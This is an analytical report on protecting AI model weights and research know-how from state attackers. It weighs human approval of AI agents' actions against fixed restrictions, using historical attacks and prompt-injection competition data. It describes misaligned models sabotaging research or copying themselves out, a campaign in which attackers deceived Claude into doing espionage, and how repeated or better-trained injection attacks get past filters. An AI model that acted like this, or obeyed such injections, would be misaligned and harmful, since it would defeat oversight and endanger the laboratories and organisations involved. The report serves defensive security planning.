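Dual authorization matters more here because private companies can't vet their staff as governments can. Custodians would undergo new checks every 13 months. That is less often than RAND recommends at SL3, but their use of sensitive systems would also be closely monitored. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private vetting is good enough against this attacker. The draft also allows a laboratory's own security chief to certify its buildings, and they ask whether that certification means much.

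Enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and any transfer too large for the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. An AI agent that looks after the servers could still prepare a transfer or check that it had worked, but it couldn't send the weights to another site by itself.

### Free to experiment, but cut off

The proposed rule is hardest to apply to AI model weights, because a laboratory's model is most attractive to a foreign state when it can do AI research by itself, which is also when the laboratory most wants to let it. Requiring a person to approve every experiment would remove much of the benefit. Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on isolation. They let protected models write and run experiments without full human review of the code, as long as the models do so in the confined areas.

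As Feng and colleagues define the terms, the draft reduces the models' agency but leaves their autonomy largely unchanged. The proposed rule defines autonomy more broadly, and by that definition the draft does reduce it, because the models can't reach the internet or move weights between sites. The draft therefore supports only one form of the rule, in which fixed restrictions tighten as the target becomes more attractive and humans approve a few critical actions but not everyday work.

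This division makes sense for theft, since a failed experiment in a confined area, unlike a theft, is usually easy to undo. It works less well against sabotage, because an agent that an attacker has corrupted could spoil months of research without sending anything out. The isolated network also needs training data and software from outside, and either could carry hidden attacks. The draft requires staff to hold this material in a separate area until software has screened it. People then review what the software flags, or only a sample if there is too much. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

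The data limit works only if a model is much larger than the results that researchers need to take out of the enclave. It could also make it impractical to train one model at several sites. A laboratory couldn't use the isolated network to sell access to its best model, because the network has no public connection. For selling access, RAND suggested tamper-proof hardware that would hold the weights and return only the model's answers, but it knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that a complete version was still probably several years from production.

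The draft describes a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but it includes no measures specific to that threat. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models, and they expect later versions to address the threat more directly. The isolated network and the data limit do serve both purposes, because they work the same way whoever is trying to move the weights. Background checks and travel reports, however, do nothing about a misaligned model. Measures specific to misaligned models would matter most for models that run experiments without full review.

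### Ideas are easier to steal than weights

A laboratory also has to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make its models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover them. It counts 44 ways to steal such knowledge and again proposes five levels of defence for five kinds of attacker.

An insight can be a few lines of code or something a researcher mentions over lunch, so limiting outgoing data offers little protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead make compartmentalisation the central principle. As few places as possible should contain a complete insight, and only people who need it should have access. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.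 Some of these measures might need years of preparation and government support.

AI agents that do research make compartments harder to maintain. Part of their appeal is that they can read every team's notes and code and notice connections that people miss, but an agent with that much access gathers many complete insights in one place. An attacker who steered it would not have to break into each compartment separately. The SL5 draft covers research know-how as well as weights, but its confined areas are outside the enclaves, so the enclaves' data limit doesn't apply to what agents learn there. A laboratory could give each agent access to only one project at a time, but that would be another fixed restriction, and the agents would miss some connections between projects.

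### What the laboratories promise

The leading AI companies have published their own frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more capable. They revise these frameworks often, so the date of any promise matters.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to protecting models at its third safety level against criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The commitment excluded states that specifically target the company and "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. When Anthropic first applied this standard, to Claude Opus 4, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and began to limit outgoing data. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do alone from what it thought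 the whole industry should do.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, one level below what Thiergart and colleagues propose for a similar case. It presented its levels as recommendations for the whole field, since thieves could otherwise turn to a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly listed types of security control and didn't commit OpenAI to stopping particular attackers. OpenAI said it would halt development of models that reached the framework's highest threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

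Anthropic's exclusions covered the attackers for whom the proposed rule would require the tightest control. Its reason was that a model at that level shouldn't add much to the harm that such states could already do. This is a reasonable argument about consequences for the public, but a state may want the weights to save its own companies years of work, even if they don't help it hurt anyone. A laboratory that bases its security on potential harm alone can be underprepared for thieves with a commercial motive and a state's resources.

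### How experts ranked permissions for AI agents

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues from the AI security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations published an agenda that ranks what the field should work on. The researchers invited 30 experts to an early interview and spoke to five, which helped them list about 60 projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, where they added ideas and rated the importance of each project. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on each one.

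Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third in importance among 68 projects, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI and behind sharing threat intelligence with laboratories. The exact rank means little because the researchers converted ratings on a five-point scale so that a 4 counted as 10 points and a 5 as 100. Permission frameworks averaged 46.0 points, and the top project averaged 46.9. If all 14 people rated the idea, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would have put it first, and changing one from 5 to 4 would have put it fifth. It also scored 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for the best project, an online collection of security guidance. That score falls when a project is difficult or when others are already working on it.

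Workshop participants rated the idea of giving AI models structured access to the outside world, in a form that human-made policies can control. Either a fixed restriction or an approval step would fit that description, so the ratings weren't specifically for human approval. Individual specialists wrote the detailed chapters afterwards, and the chapter on permissions warns of approval fatigue. It recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, so that an attacker who takes over the agent gains less.

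Another suggestion is to let an agent act provisionally and undo its work if a person later refuses. This could save a lot of waiting when an agent is editing a draft or testing code, but it would be useless for sending weights outside the laboratory.

Some authors disclose that they could profit from these recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments, and two of those three are co-founders with shares in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. According to the disclosure, permission frameworks are closely aligned with its products. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method. Most industry reports have weaker safeguards, but this review can't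 remove any influence these interests had on which projects people thought of.

The documents on weight security also come from a small group of people. Sella Nevo of RAND is an author of the 2024 report, the extension to algorithmic insights and the agenda. Two of Irregular's authors are listed as contributors to the SL5 draft. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.

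### Why two AI agents are weaker than two people

Gekker and colleagues advise companies against relying on AI agents for both steps of dual authorization, with one agent proposing a transfer and another approving it. A second approval helps because the second reviewer knows different things and makes different mistakes. But agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may deceive both.

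Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a dishonest request gets past any one reviewer 10 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets past two is:

Chance that both approve = Chance that the first is wrong × Chance that the second is wrong when the first is

If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the share of requests that both miss is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If the second reviewer misses six in ten of the requests that the first missed, the share is 6 per cent. If the second misses all of them, it is 10 per cent, and the second approval adds no protection. An attacker can also look for requests that exploit a weakness both reviewers share, which pushes the figure towards 10 per cent.

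People make related mistakes too, as the airmen at Minot did when each crew relied on the others' checks. Two colleagues may share a manager, a deadline or a habit of trusting the same person. But an attacker who bribes one still has to corrupt the other, which may take a completely different approach. With two copies of one model, the attacker may only have to repeat what worked the first time. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, though they may share much of their training data.

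Two human approvers can also share a weakness if, like the Patriot crews, they rely on the software's output. At least one of them should check a request against a source other than the agent's summary, such as the original order.

An AI reviewer can still help as a third check that can block a transfer but never approve one. An attacker who corrupted it could delay legitimate work but not authorise a theft. The two people approving the transfer would still have to avoid assuming that the AI had already done the checking.

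## Case histories of targeted attacks

Dual authorization assumes that it is hard to deceive or corrupt two people at once. Past attacks on valuable targets give some idea of how people perform under that pressure. In several cases, someone noticed the attack or repaired the damage. In others, the attackers deceived or bribed staff, or were staff themselves. Hardly any of the defenders used AI agents, so these cases are mostly evidence about human control in general.

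### People who limited the harm

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* gives the account of staff at six Ukrainian organisations, whom US investigators interviewed. The attackers opened circuit breakers remotely and disabled other equipment, probably to slow repairs. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

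Staff at the Ukrainian power distributors went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. SANS warned that companies more dependent on automation might not be able to do the same. Two months later, the Ukrainian distributors were still operating under constraints.

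This is good evidence for keeping manual operation as a fallback, but weaker evidence for requiring approval beforehand. The companies believed the attackers had already obtained genuine login details, which might have let them approve their own commands. A fixed limit on how many breakers anyone could open remotely would also have stopped the attackers, provided they couldn't change it.

Nobody has publicly explained why the attackers chose these three companies. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls them "particularly interesting targets" because their automation let someone open breakers remotely at several substations. If that is right, automation made the companies more attractive as well as more vulnerable, an effect that is lost if attractiveness is scored as a fixed property of the target. But SANS and E-ISAC inferred the companies'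 appeal from their equipment, and they say the reason for the choice is still open to debate.

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from the bank's account there. The US Department of Justice blames a group backed by North Korea. The New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because of a formatting mistake. The thieves corrected it and sent them again. This time the Fed paid five, worth $101 million, and rejected the other 30, Fortune (2016) reported.

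In an investigation for Reuters, Das and Spicer found that the five payments had gone through automatically. Staff then flagged several other orders to check whether they broke US sanctions. The word "Jupiter" in the address of a Philippine bank alarmed the Fed most, because a tanker and a shipping company on a sanctions list, both unrelated to the theft, had the same name.

A spelling mistake saved another $20 million. The thieves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation" in one order, and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked about it, according to an earlier Fortune article (2016). The remaining $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

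Human review therefore helped save about $850 million, but largely because of a match on an unrelated list. Staff had better reasons for suspicion, since most of the 35 fraudulent orders were to individuals, and none of the 285 orders Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed in the previous eight months were. But only about ten people processed such orders, sometimes reviewing hundreds in a day, and they mainly checked format, authentication and sanctions. The Fed usually looked for odd patterns the day after a payment. Card companies already had software that did this in real time, and similar software might well have caught all 35 orders. More automation would probably have helped the reviewers more than a few extra colleagues would have.

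The default when nobody answered also mattered. Fed staff sent questions to Dhaka, but it was the weekend there, and the thieves had sabotaged the bank's messaging system. When Bangladesh Bank discovered the theft on Saturday, it emailed a Fed address that staff monitored only on weekdays. The 30 suspended orders stayed unpaid throughout. If they had gone ahead after a timeout, as on the second step of Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale, the thieves could have taken nearly everything.

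The third rescue depended on one person's curiosity. Many Linux systems include xz, a free program for compressing files. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, added a backdoor to it, a hidden way into any computer that ran the affected software. Schneier writes in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that within weeks the backdoor would have been part of two versions of Linux that run most of the internet's servers.

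Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in his spare time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund says that he isn't a security researcher and that he noticed remote logins were using too much processing power. In his test, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. When he found the backdoor, it had reached mostly pre-release versions.

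Freund had no formal role in approving xz, and no rule required him to investigate a half-second delay. Automatic testing tools had reported errors weeks earlier, but Jia Tan had passed them off as an ordinary bug. Human approval wouldn't have reproduced what Freund did. An organisation could come closer by letting people outside the approval process inspect what its AI agents do and giving them time to follow up anything odd.

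### Two years of useful work

People also made the xz attack possible. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution to October 2021. For more than two years, nearly all of Jia Tan's work looked useful. Meanwhile, several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin ran the project unpaid and had mentioned health problems. He eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer, which let Jia Tan add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

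Dual authorization, the obvious remedy, might not have worked, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and still have no reason to object to it. Collin himself had reworked an earlier change that later helped the backdoor function. The change looked like a way to make the program faster, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says it may have been innocent.

Jia Tan's identity and motive remain unknown. xz would have scored poorly on most measures of attractiveness because it was one volunteer's hobby project. It was valuable to an attacker because software on a huge number of servers depended on it. Anyone who scores an AI agent as a target therefore needs to consider which other systems trust it, as well as what it directly protects.

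Before Freund discovered the backdoor, developers of another program had already removed an unnecessary link to xz that the backdoor relied on. Nobody intended this fixed restriction as a defence, but it would apparently have defeated the attack once it reached users. The attacker may have hurried for this reason.

### Guards who became attackers

Two of Indira Gandhi's guards, the Sikh police officers Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot her dead at her residence in Delhi on 31 October 1984. Four months earlier, the Indian prime minister had sent the army into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed militants. The Supreme Court of India noted in its 1988 judgment on the killing, published by Indian Kanoon, that the operation had greatly offended some Sikhs.

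Gandhi had received death threats after the operation, and the authorities had posted more guards at her home. Her security chief wanted to move Sikh officers away from her, but she objected. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) uses the case to argue that elite organisations tend to assume disloyalty happens only in other organisations. Excluding every Sikh would have treated many loyal officers as suspects because of their religion, and might have deepened the anger behind the threats. But her service needed a way to reassess its trust in individual guards after their circumstances had changed so much.

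In January 2011, Mumtaz Qadri, a police guard assigned to Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab in Pakistan, shot him dead in an Islamabad market and then surrendered. The other guards didn't stop him. Taseer had criticised the country's blasphemy law and defended a Christian woman whom a court had sentenced to death under it. According to press reports at the time, a police unit had earlier removed Qadri as a security risk, yet he was still assigned to guard Taseer.

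In both cases, the political dispute that made the leader a more likely target also gave some guards a reason to attack. The main objection to adding guards when a target becomes more attractive is that it can increase this risk, because each new guard is another armed person close to the target.

To see when the objection applies, suppose that each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, regardless of whether the others are.

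| People with access | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |

If any one person can do the damage alone, as an armed guard can, each person added increases the risk. If two have to cooperate, a group of ten is safer than a single person with sole control, but a group of fifty is not, because an attacker has so many possible pairs to recruit. These figures understate the risk from large groups whose members share a grievance. The two officers who killed Indira Gandhi had the same motive, so a rule that guards must work in pairs might not have saved her.

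Bribing someone who can only approve or refuse an AI agent's proposals gives an attacker less than bribing a bodyguard would. The attacker still has to get the agent to propose the harmful action, which would have been enough without the approval step. So an approver with no other powers, however corrupt, can't make that action easier to bring about. The insider objection is much stronger if the approver can also give the agent instructions, change its permissions or see secrets.

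For a head of state, that last condition is hard to avoid, because anyone who approves a motorcade route knows the route in advance. A laboratory can avoid it more easily, because a person can approve a transfer of model weights without being able to open the files. On a power grid, a corrupt approver could do harm by refusing, for example by blocking a disconnection that would have stopped a fault from spreading.

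### Bribes and a fake meeting

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support workers to copy customer data. The breach affected about 70,000 people. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet, but it refused to pay. Coinbase estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million, including repayments to customers who had been tricked.

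The support workers could see names, addresses and some account details, but they had no access to passwords or to the keys that control customers' funds, so bribing them didn't let attackers move money directly. This fixed restriction worked even though the company had misjudged some of its workers. It would work in much the same way for an AI support agent, since an attacker who took over the agent would gain only the agent's access.

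The engineering company Arup lost about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) to fraud in early 2024, and no employee is publicly known to have been complicit. A finance worker in Hong Kong received a request for secret transactions, purportedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Hong Kong police, the worker was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. The worker made 15 transfers before checking with head office.

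The employee had doubts and sought confirmation, as an approver should, but did so on a call the attackers had set up. A second approver on that call would probably have agreed too. Ringing the chief financial officer on a known number would probably have uncovered the fraud. People who approve an AI agent's transfers will face similar deceptions, so dual authorization should require at least one check through a channel that the requester didn't choose.

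### An attack on an automatic safety system

In 2017 attackers tried to disable the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system halts parts of the plant, without waiting for human approval, when it detects dangerous conditions such as excessive pressure. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the attackers' software could have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. A US grand jury has indicted an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack, but no court has convicted the employee.

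The attack failed because the software caused a fault, and the safety system responded by shutting down part of the plant. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a check on the system's own code had failed. E&E News reports that engineers in the control room noticed nothing unusual. If the system had needed their permission to shut down, they would have had little reason to give it.

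The plant shut down twice. After the first shutdown, in June, specialists from the equipment's manufacturer tested the system and took a suspect unit back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Investigators found the attackers' software only after the second shutdown, in August. Analysts later called the June visit a missed opportunity, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

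This case counts against a simple version of the proposed rule, because the automatic system kept the plant safe when people didn't see the danger. But the system had one narrow job, and stopping was usually the safe thing to do. An AI agent that runs a whole refinery has many more ways to cause harm.

The attackers could overwrite a safety device only if staff had left it in a setting that allowed changes. So the plant needed tighter control over changes to the safety system, but it didn't need to require human approval for the system's emergency actions. The same approach would suit an AI system on a grid. It could take emergency actions without approval, but two people at the site would have to authorise any change to its software or limits.

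The attackers' motive is still unclear. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on fairly good terms in 2017, and some observers suggested to E&E News that Petro Rabigh was a convenient place to practise before attacking somewhere else. If so, the plant's appeal as a target had little to do with what it produced, and its managers would have had trouble estimating that appeal.

### Attacks run largely by AI

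In most of these attacks, skilled people had to do much of the work, which limited how many targets they could pursue. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which its model, Claude, did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

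The attackers got Claude to help by falsely presenting the work as a security company's test of defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, collected login details, and copied and sorted private data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers couldn't rely on everything it reported.

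Some security specialists doubted the estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since it argued that companies should use AI like Claude for defence. It could see only the attackers' use of Claude, not what they did with other tools. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but developments in 2026 have made it hard to dispute that AI can carry out much of an attack.

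About seven months after Anthropic's disclosure, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced models would fundamentally change cyber operations within months, according to Burak Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute. The warning followed a controlled evaluation in which an advanced model exploited a chain of weaknesses across simulated company networks. A simulation can't show how often real attackers succeed this way, but Anthropic expects many more attackers to adopt the methods in its disclosure.

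### When attacks become cheap

A falling cost of attack could weaken the proposed rule by making attractiveness a poorer guide to who gets attacked. Roughly speaking, an attack is worth trying if:

Chance of success × Gain > Cost + Risk to the attacker

Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, and its cost and risk together are equivalent to €50,000. It is worthwhile only if success would bring in more than €500,000. If AI cuts the €50,000 to €500, that threshold falls to €5,000. A successful attack on a president, a national grid or a leading AI laboratory was already worth well over €500,000. One on a dentist's surgery may have been worth less than that but more than €5,000. If so, the surgery is now a target too, and its likelihood of being attacked at all is closer to the laboratory's.

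Anthropic says the barriers to sophisticated attacks have dropped substantially, and that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to attack on a large scale. Attackers who try thousands of organisations will mostly get into the badly defended ones, whatever those organisations are worth. An AI agent at a small company may therefore need strong restrictions even if nobody is particularly interested in the company.

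But attractive targets still draw a different kind of attack. In the campaign that Anthropic described, people chose about thirty organisations, and Claude then looked for the most valuable databases inside them. The xz attacker spent more than two years on a single project. AI can also reduce the effort such persistence takes, so a state may put the effort it saves into harder targets. A target's attractiveness may now be a better predictor of how determined and well prepared its attackers will be than of whether anyone will attack it.

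The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank seem to have considered both how much they could steal and how weak the bank's security was. The bank had access to a very large account in New York, but it had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10. If the thieves had cared only about the amount, they would have tried to rob the New York Fed itself. Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* describes a US indictment that accuses the same hackers of attacking banks in Vietnam and Taiwan.

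Attacks that are easy to repeat also put more pressure on human reviewers. If a dishonest request has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a reviewer, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the reviewer learns nothing from earlier attempts. A sensible system would suspend an agent after a few suspicious requests, but an attacker could exploit this by triggering suspensions until the organisation relaxed the limit. If the agent lacks a capability altogether, an attacker can't get it to use that capability by sending more requests.

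AI agents need stricter minimum restrictions than they did when attacks were expensive. Any agent that reads material from strangers should have narrow permissions, whoever owns it. How attractive a target is can still help decide which organisations need further safeguards, such as having two people check unusual transfers through separate channels.

### Attacks that nobody hears about

People outside the victim organisation often learn of an attack only because the damage is visible. Ukraine's electricity distributors couldn't hide a blackout, and Bangladesh Bank had to account for a missing $81 million. But a laboratory may never learn that someone has copied its model weights. Investigators can therefore learn more from public cases about sabotage and stolen money than about espionage, which is the greater worry for an AI laboratory.

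Failed attacks are even harder to study. After the attempt on the Saudi refinery, the same group spent part of 2018 trying to break into a US company that ran similar plants. It failed, but the public learned of this only in 2022, when the Department of Justice unsealed the indictment. The department didn't explain the failure in its announcement. An alert employee, an automatic filter or a mistake by the attackers could have caused it.

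This secrecy can distort the comparison between people and machines in either direction. We can't tell from a list of assassinations how often guards turn on the people they protect, because a guard who kills a prime minister becomes famous and the thousands who do their jobs properly attract no attention. Newspapers celebrated the engineer who found the xz backdoor, but nobody can count the backdoors that reviewers have missed.

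None of these cases shows how the same attack would have gone if the defenders had given their systems less autonomy. The two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh came closest to a repeated trial, but they differed in how thoroughly people investigated. The thieves sent the New York Fed the same payment orders twice in one day, and the main difference was that they had corrected the format the second time. Researchers have to stage the attacks themselves to isolate the effect of autonomy.

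## Experiments on AI agents and human reviewers under attack

Researchers who stage attacks can count the failures as well as the successes, and can try the same attack on several systems. The proposed rule rests on the assumptions that determined attackers often manage to steer an agent that acts alone, and that a human reviewer would stop much of what gets through. Most experiments test only one of these assumptions, because prompt injection tests usually don't include a reviewer, and studies of human reviewers usually involve no attacker.

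The experiments also don't vary how much the target is worth. They can show that more effort brings more success, but the claim that valuable targets attract more effort rests on real cases, such as the two-year attack on xz.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

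Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (agent alone) | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% (a reviewer catches nine in ten) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The reviewer cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the chance returns to 63 per cent if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts. Needing ten times as many attempts is a serious obstacle if each one requires recruiting an insider, but it adds little difficulty if a program can send another email for almost nothing.

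### Public competitions

Competitions supply real values for p. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests. On a selected set of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100 per cent for most models within ten attempts. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

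*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of this. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

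Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas by the end. Over the whole competition, they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. With a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts that they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and participants probably didn't spread their attempts evenly.

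Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. Real attackers usually know less. But a foreign intelligence service could learn a good deal about a laboratory's agents over several months, and would spend far more than $40,000. The competition's rates are not an upper bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

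Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. These results support Gekker and colleagues' advice not to leave both halves of dual authorization to AI, even if the models come from different developers.

### One attempt and fifteen

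AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 uses a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt.

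| Test and model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| July: Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| July: GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| September: Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| September: Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |

In every row, attackers succeed more often when they make more attempts, though the increase is smaller than the formula predicts. Rounding could explain some of the gap at the lowest rates. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer in September, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24 and 53 per cent of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without their special protections against prompt injection. It believes that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through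 their public services, which may include such protections.

The gap between the formula and the measured rates grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that older model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. The formula gives 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, where the formula gives near certainty. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

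The most likely explanation is that p differs from one situation to another. Suppose that half of an organisation's agents never fall for an attack and the other half fall for it 2 per cent of the time. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of breaking a randomly chosen agent within 100 attempts is 43 per cent instead of 63. An attacker who can find out which agents are weak and targets one of them has an 87 per cent chance. A single average rate can therefore overstate the risk for the organisation's strongest agents and understate it for the weakest.

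### A better-prepared attacker

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time in July and 4.8 per cent in September. The main difference was that the September test used new scenarios and attacks. In September, Anthropic's filters also redirected some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they do in its products. A success rate depends on both the model and the attackers, so it goes out of date when either changes.

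Tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In the September tests, its existing version succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68 per cent of attempts, with at least one success in 27 scenarios. A new version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts, with at least one success in all 40. Both versions had the same number of attempts, so the difference came from preparation and skill.

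This is the strongest experimental support for the rule's assumption about determined attackers, but the test strongly favoured the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. Anthropic calls it a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have such an advantage. Most organisations could probably assume the same, but an AI laboratory might not be able to, because a state that had stolen enough information about its systems could build a copy to practise on.

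The result for Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because its filters passed some requests to Opus 4.8. The new attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts, but in none of the 2,826 where Fable 5.1 answered the request itself. The filters were meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but they made the system easier to hijack.

Automatic checks cut the new attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths without any human approval. The rate fell from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent when Anthropic turned on software that looks for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios, so the checks would be much more useful if they also led someone to stop the attacker early.

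In a separate July test of agents that use web browsers, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic combined these checks with a filter on the agent's actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on this result, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The test included ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in total. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.23 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 300 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Another reason for caution is that Opus 5 had also looked strong in coding until it was tested against the new, better attacker.

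OpenAI has seen a similar contrast between direct and hidden attacks. In its tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct prompt injection and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### When a failed attempt raises the alarm

The formula lets the attacker go on trying for ever. Anthropic points out that real attackers risk detection with each attempt, though its tests don't measure that risk. Suppose that a failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. On each attempt, the chance of success is p and the chance of an alarm is (1 − p) × d. The attacker continues until one or the other happens, so:

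Chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

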